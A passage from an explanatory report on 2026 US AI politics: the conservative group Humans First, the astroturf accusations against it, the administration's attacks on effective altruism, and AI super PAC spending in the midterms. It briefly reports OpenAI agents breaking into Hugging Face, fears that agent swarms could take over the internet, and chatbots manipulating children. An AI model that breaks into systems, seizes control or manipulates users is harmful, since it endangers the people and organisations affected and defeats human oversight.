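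Officials had instead spent weeks on an order that would let companies volunteer their best models for security testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign it on May 21 and that executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he postponed it indefinitely. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all called him. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory, an outcome close to what the signatories wanted.

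On June 2 Trump signed a weaker version in private. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. According to the Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*, the order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" for new models.

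In the autumn, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development (Los Angeles Times, *At the epicenter of AI*, 2026). The signatories of the May letter had specifically rejected self-policing.

The letter therefore failed on its main demand. There is also little reason to credit it for the order Trump did sign, because officials were already negotiating that order before he received the letter. Support from Republican voters did not help either. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published the day after the postponement, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

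The administration was less opposed to approving models than its order implied. Kahn notes that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. In that one case officials were already deciding who could use a frontier model, though without a general rule.

### The July protests

In June, Humans First called for a national day of protest against data centers on July 18. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) quotes the group's complaint about the centers' "unchecked expansion". Kremer told The Daily Wire that the moment resembled 2009, when a similar gap between elites and the conservative base produced the Tea Party. Marjorie Taylor Greene supported the protests.

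There is no reliable figure for the protests' size. The day before the protests, The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* (2026) described dozens of planned events in more than 20 states. Spitfire News reported nearly 150 planned protests. Both figures cover events that organisers had announced, and nobody has published a national count of who came.

At least three publications reported from Kenilworth, New Jersey, a town of fewer than 8,500 people where the cloud-computing company CoreWeave is building a $1.8 billion data center complex. A local group, the Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, led the protest there, which drew more than 30 people despite wildfire smoke and rain heavy enough to flood the roads. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise it, said she got involved after seeing a Facebook advertisement. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for one. Humans First had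 posted about the day on social media and invited local groups to sign up.

The protesters who talked to Transformer included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. None seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. Spaziani learned from a journalist that day about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said.

The group's opponents found other organisers who were not conservatives. The Dossier identified one in Gilroy, California, who had celebrated the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and a Biden donor in Nevada. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) makes the same case and reproduces posts by the Innovation Council, a group that supports Trump's AI policy. The article relies on a Fox News Digital review, which found that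 a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised a protest near Chicago and that footage of five other protests showed small crowds.

Not all the accusations held up. Logan Dobson of the political consultancy Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that people in the group's protest photographs were AI-generated. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* reports that Andreessen helped spread another claim, that Humans First was really a socialist group opposed to immigration enforcement.

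The opponents showed that the day was not the conservative uprising Humans First had advertised. But a Green Party member who campaigns against a data center sincerely opposes it, so her presence is not evidence that the protest was fake. Humans First had also said in advance that anyone could come, although it was mainly trying to rally conservatives, as TechRadar reported. In Kenilworth, at least, Humans First had attached its national name to a local campaign that was already under way and had little connection to the organisation.

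### How much of the astroturf charge is true

Schachtel named Zhang and Agarwal as the incorporators of Humans First in March, and Transformer later confirmed it. Both have an interest in the argument. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, while Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the Moskovitz-backed grant-maker that has also been a major donor to CAIS. Because these interests favor opposite conclusions, their agreement on the founders and on CAIS's role is good evidence that those facts are right.

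It is less clear whether Humans First hid its origins. Schachtel complained that its website did not mention the two founders. But when Spitfire News asked about funding at the Manhattan town hall, an organiser said that CAIS had incubated the group and that it had since become independent. This was within weeks of the launch, before the group turned conservative.

The group has been less open about money. In August Kremer told Transformer that it had not yet repaid the CAIS loan, and she would not say how large the loan was. Humans First did not answer a question about whether it had other funders. American nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors publicly, and many of the group's opponents don't name theirs. But Humans First began by asking politicians to refuse money from AI companies, and Kremer accuses those companies of having "bought off everybody" in Washington. Her critics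 can therefore fairly complain about how little the group says about its own funding.

Kremer denies that Moskovitz funds Humans First. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner, adding that he had given nothing to CAIS for several years and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. No evidence of a direct gift has emerged. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and The Dossier puts the total above $12 million. Some of that money may have helped CAIS afford the loan, but a nonprofit's funds mix together and no published record traces this money. Until it is repaid, a loan also helps the borrower much as a donation would.

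In April, Schachtel wrote in The Dossier that the group's staff were being paid "in effect" to deliver a message drafted by left-wing donors. This claim goes beyond the records, and he produced no instruction, contract or draft to support it. His "final piece of evidence" was that Humans First had changed from bipartisan to conservative without any internal backlash, which he thought no genuine movement could do, but Allen left because of the change.

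Schachtel had also granted in March that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's doubts about AI might be sincere, saying that the people behind the coalition "didn't build these views. They harvested them." This is hard to reconcile with a story about scripts. Allen, too, had been warning about transhumanism on Bannon's programme long before CAIS had an organisation to offer him.

Kremer says she joined because she kept reading about chatbots that had manipulated children or helped adults to commit crimes or take their own lives. She told Transformer that until a couple of months earlier she "didn't even know" what effective altruism was. She would probably deny being anyone's mouthpiece whether or not it was true, but her actions since make the denial more believable. The May letter closely followed the safety field's agenda, and two of its signatories worked for safety organisations, but a month later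 she was campaigning about data centers. That would be an odd choice for someone taking instructions from people whose main concern is losing control of frontier models.

The evidence better supports a more modest criticism. CAIS staff wanted a conservative movement, asked around for someone to lead it, and lent it money. They did not need to tell Kremer what to say, because they could pick someone willing to make roughly the argument they wanted and help her reach more people. Donors of every kind influence politics this way, but it makes the prominence of Humans First a poor measure of how many conservatives were already demanding AI safety. The opposition in places such as Kenilworth is better evidence of public feeling, though it concerns data centers.

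### The bus tour and the missing progressive group

In September, Humans First took its "AI Data Center Revolt" bus tour around the country. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, reported that Kremer was listed as a Georgia member of the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body. Talcott expected the tour to make close midterm races harder for Republican candidates, who had to choose between siding with Trump, who supported data centers, and siding with their voters, who disliked them.

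The bus left Texas on September 12 and had made 29 stops by the time it reached Brigham City, Utah, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*. The group demanded local control over new data centers, protection for electricity customers and natural resources, and an end to "corporate welfare for Big Tech". It also wanted to stop governments from forcing landowners to sell property for data centers, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026).

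None of these demands would require a company to test a model. In Fox 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County*, Kylie Jane Kremer, a senior adviser to Humans First, says the group began as "an AI safety company" and that "we're not even anti-data center". By her account, Humans First is joining a fight that residents were already in. That may earn it goodwill it can later use for other causes.

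Republicans were turning against data centers anyway. Pew found that 42% of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life, up from 24% in January. Humans First may have contributed to this shift, but rising electricity bills and dozens of local disputes are enough to explain it.

The tour ended in October in the San Francisco area, with stops outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. By then the bus had covered more than 8,000 miles, according to *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The group presented a 13-point charter that dealt mainly with citizens' rights, local control and unconstitutional surveillance. Kremer also joined a panel with AI specialists in Berkeley, where she rejected the idea that a machine could have a soul or become conscious.

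The progressive half has developed more slowly. In August, Transformer reported that this half was still becoming a separate organisation and had not announced an executive director. McCoy, who had led it since the launch, had left. The conservative half had meanwhile taken on six new advisers and staff, several of them from Trump's campaigns or his first administration.

The safety field had wanted one organisation that could talk to both parties, and the November elections made such an organisation more useful. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they will need some Republican senators and Trump's signature to pass most laws. Kremer has a plausible way to reach those Republicans and the president, but she gave up her formal links to the people who could best approach the Democrats.

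## The White House campaign against effective altruism

David Sacks called Humans First a front for effective altruists, an accusation he had already made against the whole AI safety field. In September 2026 the White House and the Pentagon adopted the accusation, presenting the fear of AI as the work of a rich, left-leaning movement that few voters had heard of.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

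In November 2025, when he was still Trump's AI adviser, Sacks claimed on X that Americans distrusted AI because a network of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion to frighten them (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He called this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction.

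The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organisations that warn about AI. She lists hundreds of them and traces much of their money to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count they have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She concludes the field is "top down" rather than a grassroots movement.

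That total includes technical research as well as advocacy, so it overstates what the donors spent on persuading the public. As evidence that the money had changed minds, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, so the poll doesn't show that the donations caused the gap. If the donors had created the distrust, Americans should worry mainly about extinction, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The October 2026 poll in which extinction ranked last among AI's dangers supports his claim.

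### From Coxon's resignation to the Pentagon's slogan

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had understood, but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to behave responsibly.

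Coxon's post drew more than 170 million views. He was warning about future systems, and told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction and could at worst hack into infrastructure. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving models the aims their makers intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

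On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) gives his two main reasons as AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down was worth the drawbacks and asked the government to help coordinate with other countries.

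In Ireland that Sunday, Trump called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force, Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. On Monday he posted about the subject six times. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him comparing the idea of an AI takeover to "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia. He called AI's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. Share prices had slipped that morning on the prospect of a slowdown. Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed.

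At about the same time, an account belonging to the Pentagon's technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired EA's founders, writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took the post for satire. Other officials also criticized EA. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, calling EA's ideology "dangerous".

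By September 15, effective altruism had become Trump's "new AI bogeyman" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) then described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

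A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Some effective altruists do try to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, including shrimp, because people kill hundreds of billions of them a year. Others give to the poor. Singer cites an estimate by GiveWell that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 human lives.

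### How the parties responded

The Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, called for urgent action, while House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted AI companies to police themselves. Johnson told reporters that by "hoax" Trump meant the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

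Johnson's statement is much milder than Trump's, which denied that AI could take over at all. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could agree with Johnson, because they too expect people to be alive in ten years. Johnson also left some room for government involvement. According to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026), he expected Trump to meet the companies' leaders and discuss how much there should be.

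Both parties were less united than their leaders suggested. The Economist article in the Hindustan Times reports that on the day of Trump's posts, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to rebuild ties between Democrats and the technology industry. The project's funder, the investor Ron Conway, had also supported a super PAC that helped weaken state AI laws. Among Republicans, Vice President JD Vance said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop on their own, while John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill was expected to let the government ask a court to block the release of a model.

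### The evidence for an EA network

The administration accuses effective altruists of leaning left, funding the AI safety field, having close ties to AI companies, and planning the September alarm together.

The claim that effective altruists lean left is correct. Forlini cites a 2024 EA Forum survey in which 70% placed themselves on the left, and some effective altruists have argued for open borders. But the movement only partly overlaps with AI safety, and its members' politics do not make testing AI models a left-wing policy. Josh Hawley, one of the most conservative senators, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were sponsoring a bill that would force developers to submit their models to the government for testing.

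The claim about money is largely true, since Open Philanthropy had been the field's main funder for years. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work and sees enormous potential in AI.

Effective altruism has close personal ties to Anthropic. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007, was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky also works at the company. Bankman-Fried was an early investor. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, reproduces a post in which the pro-Trump Innovation Council says Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round in 2022. Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism.

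These ties matter most when someone checks a company's work. Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside its laboratory, and critics expected it to choose METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares such evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation, whom many conservatives regard as censors. It warns that a partisan group will again gain control over a technology by claiming to be neutral. The comparison is loose, since testing whether a model can break into a computer is different from deciding what people may say. But the public has good reason to want evaluators who don't belong to the company's social circle.

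The evidence that effective altruists planned the alarm is much weaker. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the most detailed case that they did. It starts with the July letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow automated AI research. Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation.

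Nearly every open letter has organisers, and in a small field many of them will have worked for the same donors. To show that the crisis was premeditated, the article would need evidence that these people planned the events that caused the alarm. The largest of those events was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out and OpenAI disclosed. The search for a network also began with its conclusion. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material* describes how right-wing influencers first asked whether Coxon's post was part of a campaign, then followed the money and kept finding the EA label.

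Coxon does not look like a paid agent. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their stock, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he gave up stock by leaving. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone taking part in a smear campaign would be unlikely to volunteer. But advocates quickly made use of him. A week after he resigned, he was on the programme of the Pro-Human Assembly, as Curi (2026) reported in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*.

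The fear is also older than the network. Singer points out that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the possibility in the 1950s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning of extinction in the 2000s, before EA took shape. The donors helped turn this worry into a profession with salaries, fellowships and access to Congress. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an EA conference in October, told AFP, in a report published by Khaleej Times, that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He meant this as praise, but Sacks could cite it as evidence of the network's influence.

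### What motive and funding can prove

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A researcher then warns of one, and the listener believes the researcher would be ten times as likely to do so if the danger were real as if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the listener's estimate should rise to about 34%. If the listener then learns that a donor pays the researcher to give the same warning whatever the facts are, the warning no longer provides evidence about the danger, and the estimate should return to 5%.

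The estimate of the risk should not fall below 5%. Even if Sacks could prove that every warning came from a paid advocate, he would only remove a reason for worry. He would need evidence about the technology to show that the risk is small. Adelstein made the same point, saying that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a risk.

Funding can still distort a debate. Donors choose which questions researchers study, so the public may hear ten arguments that a danger is real and none that it isn't. The remedy is to look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's honesty, or that comes from someone with a reason to hide it. For example, OpenAI gained nothing by announcing that its agents had attacked another company. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction in public, which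 makes little sense if the warnings are marketing.

The critics also disagree about the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argues that Amodei and Altman want rules that only large companies can afford, which would create a cartel and make them more powerful. The same rules could hardly both ruin the leading companies and protect them. The cartel argument, which Bannon and Chip Roy share, is the more serious one. It is a good reason to write rules that small companies can follow, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

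The same reasoning applies to Sacks and his allies. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies, but their profits don't make them wrong about the risk.

The administration took some warnings about AI seriously. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described how officials who had dismissed safety concerns were arranging for the Commerce Department to review advanced models. Trump wrote on September 14 that his government had stopped Anthropic from doing bad or "potentially bad" things. Officials can consistently believe that AI helps hackers and will never take over the world, but it is harder to reconcile the claim that a president is the only guardrail anyone needs with the claim that AI poses no danger.

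### Why effective altruists were a safe target

Steve Bannon and the opponents of data centers were doing Sacks more harm than the effective altruists were. They were also more obvious enemies, since most effective altruists like technology. Leicht, trying to explain Sacks's earlier attacks, pointed out that "there are no effective altruists in the GOP" and no senators who made AI safety their cause. If Sacks had been as scornful about jobs or children's mental health, powerful Republicans would have started asking why the tech right was so close to the president. Leicht also thought that old Silicon Valley quarrels and the safety movement's mistakes had played a part.

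This explanation fits most of what happened in September. The day after Trump's posts, Bannon accused the AI companies of hiding the danger of their products, and the administration's allies kept attacking Amodei. The label also let officials reject mandatory testing without naming Hawley, whose bill would require it. Leicht's point about senators had become less true by then, because Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had both taken up parts of the safety agenda, though neither was an effective altruist.

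Trump was less careful than the theory predicts. He described the conspiracy as one against "AI and Data Centers", which put him at odds with Republican voters who were fighting data centers near their homes.

### Who spread the attack online

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the campaign. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and to identify dozens of accounts promoting the attack. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of argument, which included calling EA a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

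All of these arguments were old, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups with industry ties, such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concluded that people who call AI safety a paid influence campaign were largely running such a campaign themselves.

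Johnston's data show that well-connected accounts pushed the message hard. They cannot show how much of the backlash came from those accounts, because he selected accounts that had taken part in it. Posts would also rise suddenly if many people who already disliked AI safety read the same viral resignation on the same day. Johnston reports evidence against a purely industry campaign. Some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and a few critics on the left dismissed the warnings as hype that helps AI companies. Johnston also concedes that many well-funded groups are spreading the opposite message, and he plainly sympathises with them. His evidence about who profits from the backlash is of little help in judging the size of the risk, and the same is true of Weiss-Blatt's map of donors.

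### Effects on Republicans and on the choice of auditors

Forlini noted that worry about AI seemed to have grown since the attacks on EA began. The Democratic pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in about a week after Coxon's resignation as it had in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately, even when the question mentioned the risk from China.

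The campaign's effect on Republicans is harder to measure, because polls taken before and after Trump's posts asked different questions, and conservative Republicans had already been growing less worried since 2023. A pollster could measure it by showing the slogan to a random half of a Republican sample and asking everyone the same questions. The campaign probably gave Trump's loyal supporters a reason to stay with him and persuaded few others. It may have had more influence on Republican members of Congress. Lori Trahan told reporters that they found it harder to back a safety bill once the president had called the danger a hoax.

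The attacks may also have affected who checks the companies' models. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which relays a Washington Post report of October 6, says Sacks accused METR of being too close to Anthropic to count as independent. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that it would set up an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. Sacks then said on his podcast that auditors, not nonprofits, should oversee AI. A large consulting firm has fewer ties to EA, but it depends on fees from the companies it would judge, and METR's researchers have more experience with dangerous behaviour in AI models.

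Brad Carson, co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Post that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful regulation, but that the public sided with the advocates. Effective altruists found some benefit in the attention. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that people were now curious about the movement and that its ideas were "just strange enough" that others could sincerely misunderstand them.

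### Trump's partial change of tone

On October 4, less than three weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump announced an AI task force named the Super Intelligence Force, adopting the safety field's word for the technology. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. But Trump also gave places on it to Sacks and Emil Michael. The month before, Michael had compared the philosophy behind the warnings of extinction to that of a death cult.

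In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That position allows voluntary agreements and one-off interventions, such as the temporary ban on an Anthropic model, but not the mandatory testing that Hawley, Bannon and the safety advocates all want.

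## Political spending on AI in the 2026 midterm elections

While the White House was attacking the donors behind AI safety, both sides of the debate were spending heavily on the midterm elections. The two largest networks, one favoring light national rules in place of state AI laws and the other favoring stricter safeguards, put in a combined total of more than $110 million. Most of their advertisements did not mention AI.

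### The rival networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna. It supports candidates of either party who favour a single national framework for AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the PAC might never have existed if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws.

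Public First Action followed a few months later, founded by two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), its priorities include preserving states' power to regulate AI, protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. The group is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can engage in politics without publicly naming its donors, and it funds three super PACs.

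Most of the figures below come from federal filings analysed in Koltai's (2026) *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* gives Leading the Future's totals up to October 14. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* gives the total that Public First Action reported for itself. Anthropic had given the group $20 million by the time of that report and gave another $20 million in July.

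| Group | Candidates it supports | Money received |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Both parties, through other committees | $76 million |
| Think Big | Democrats | $20 million from Leading the Future |
| American Mission | Republicans | $20 million from Leading the Future |
| Public First Action | Both parties, through other committees | More than $80 million |
| Public First PAC | Both parties | $1 million from Public First Action, plus gifts from named donors |
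| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democrats | $15.4 million from Public First Action, $4 million from Public First PAC |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Republicans | $7.9 million from Public First Action, $0.3 million from Public First PAC |

Adding up the rows would count some money two or three times, because a dollar that passes through three committees appears in three filings. Leading the Future paid out $52 million, including $47 million to other committees, and reported no campaign advertising of its own.

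After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at more than $63 million. Public First supplied its own figure, which is hard to match with federal records. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* attributed about $27 million of this to Leading the Future, which leaves roughly $23 million for Public First. Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election, so Public First's total may include state races and issue campaigns.

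Meta concentrated on state elections, which federal filings do not cover. It announced $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a committee in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). These were budgets, so actual spending may differ. AlterNet's *Explosive warning issued about who's really pulling Trump's strings* names two more Meta committees, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow. In Texas, where Meta owns data centers and officials disagree about regulating them, a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries.

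The White House disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats. After the group hired a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Trump's longtime adviser Taylor Budowich leads Innovation Council Action, another 501(c)(4) that does not disclose its donors. It attacked safety advocates online in September.

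### Where a donor's name disappears

If a donor gives $100,000 to Public First PAC to help a Democrat who supports AI safety rules, the donor's name appears in a federal filing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic openly gave $1 million to the PAC's network.

If she gives the money to Public First Action instead, the nonprofit keeps her name private. It can then pass $100,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC, whose filing lists Public First Action as the donor. When the PAC buys a television advertisement, viewers see only the PAC's name. A reporter can trace the money from the advertisement to the nonprofit, but not to her.

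Brockman's money is easier to trace. It goes to Leading the Future, which discloses him as a donor, then to Think Big, which spends it on an advertisement. A voter who has never heard of Think Big could find the donors by looking up two sets of filings.

Leading the Future's disclosures also have gaps. It funds a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI, which almost certainly has other, unnamed donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

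### One committee for each party

Public First Action probably has separate committees because primary voters distrust anyone who helps the other side. News Radio KOTA's *Two House races take center stage* (2026), a Fox News report, described Defending Our Values as a conservative super PAC. A person familiar with its plans said it had picked two House candidates who could help preserve the Republican majority, take on Big Tech, protect children online and outpace China. That pitch would have been hard to make under a name that also appeared on advertisements for Democrats.

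The committees' advertisements used Trump in nearly opposite ways, presenting his praise as a recommendation to Republican voters and his immigration raids as a threat to Democratic voters. In Utah, where the network supported the Republican congresswoman Celeste Maloy, Wieder reported in *'I got crushed'* that an advertisement for her began, "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down'". In New York, Jobs and Democracy warned that "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat" and accused the billionaires of paying to "prop up ICE raids on our community". (ICE is the federal agency that carries out the raids.)

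Leading the Future's affiliates also changed their message about MAGA from one contest to another. American Mission called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", while Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA".

*Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News report, quotes Carson on why the advertisements did not mention AI. He said AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that worries about prices, corruption and tech billionaires were inseparable from it. His first point fits the polls, and groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long campaigned on issues other than their own. But a candidate who wins on immigration has no public mandate to regulate AI, and voters who saw only these advertisements learned nothing about AI's risks.

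### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former Palantir data scientist, sponsored the RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025. It requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents promptly. When Bores ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, about 42% of their primary spending.

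The first attack did mention AI, claiming that Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI", according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. It also tied him to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022. Think Big later told Democrats that "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE". Bores says he left the company, Palantir, because of that work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had given money to Leading the Future's network.

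Jobs and Democracy eventually ran an advertisement about Bores's record. The advertisement said he "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be". Another super PAC, Dream NYC, added more than $1.7 million. Its two largest donors work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, so the side that spent more lost. Lasher and Bores had both been near the top of the polls in a field that also included a member of the Kennedy family. The attacks may have turned voters against Bores, and support from a network tied to an AI company may have made it easier to believe that tech billionaires were behind him. The result alone does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

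The victory also brought setbacks for Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days and credited the surge to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

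### Primaries in Utah, Montana and North Carolina

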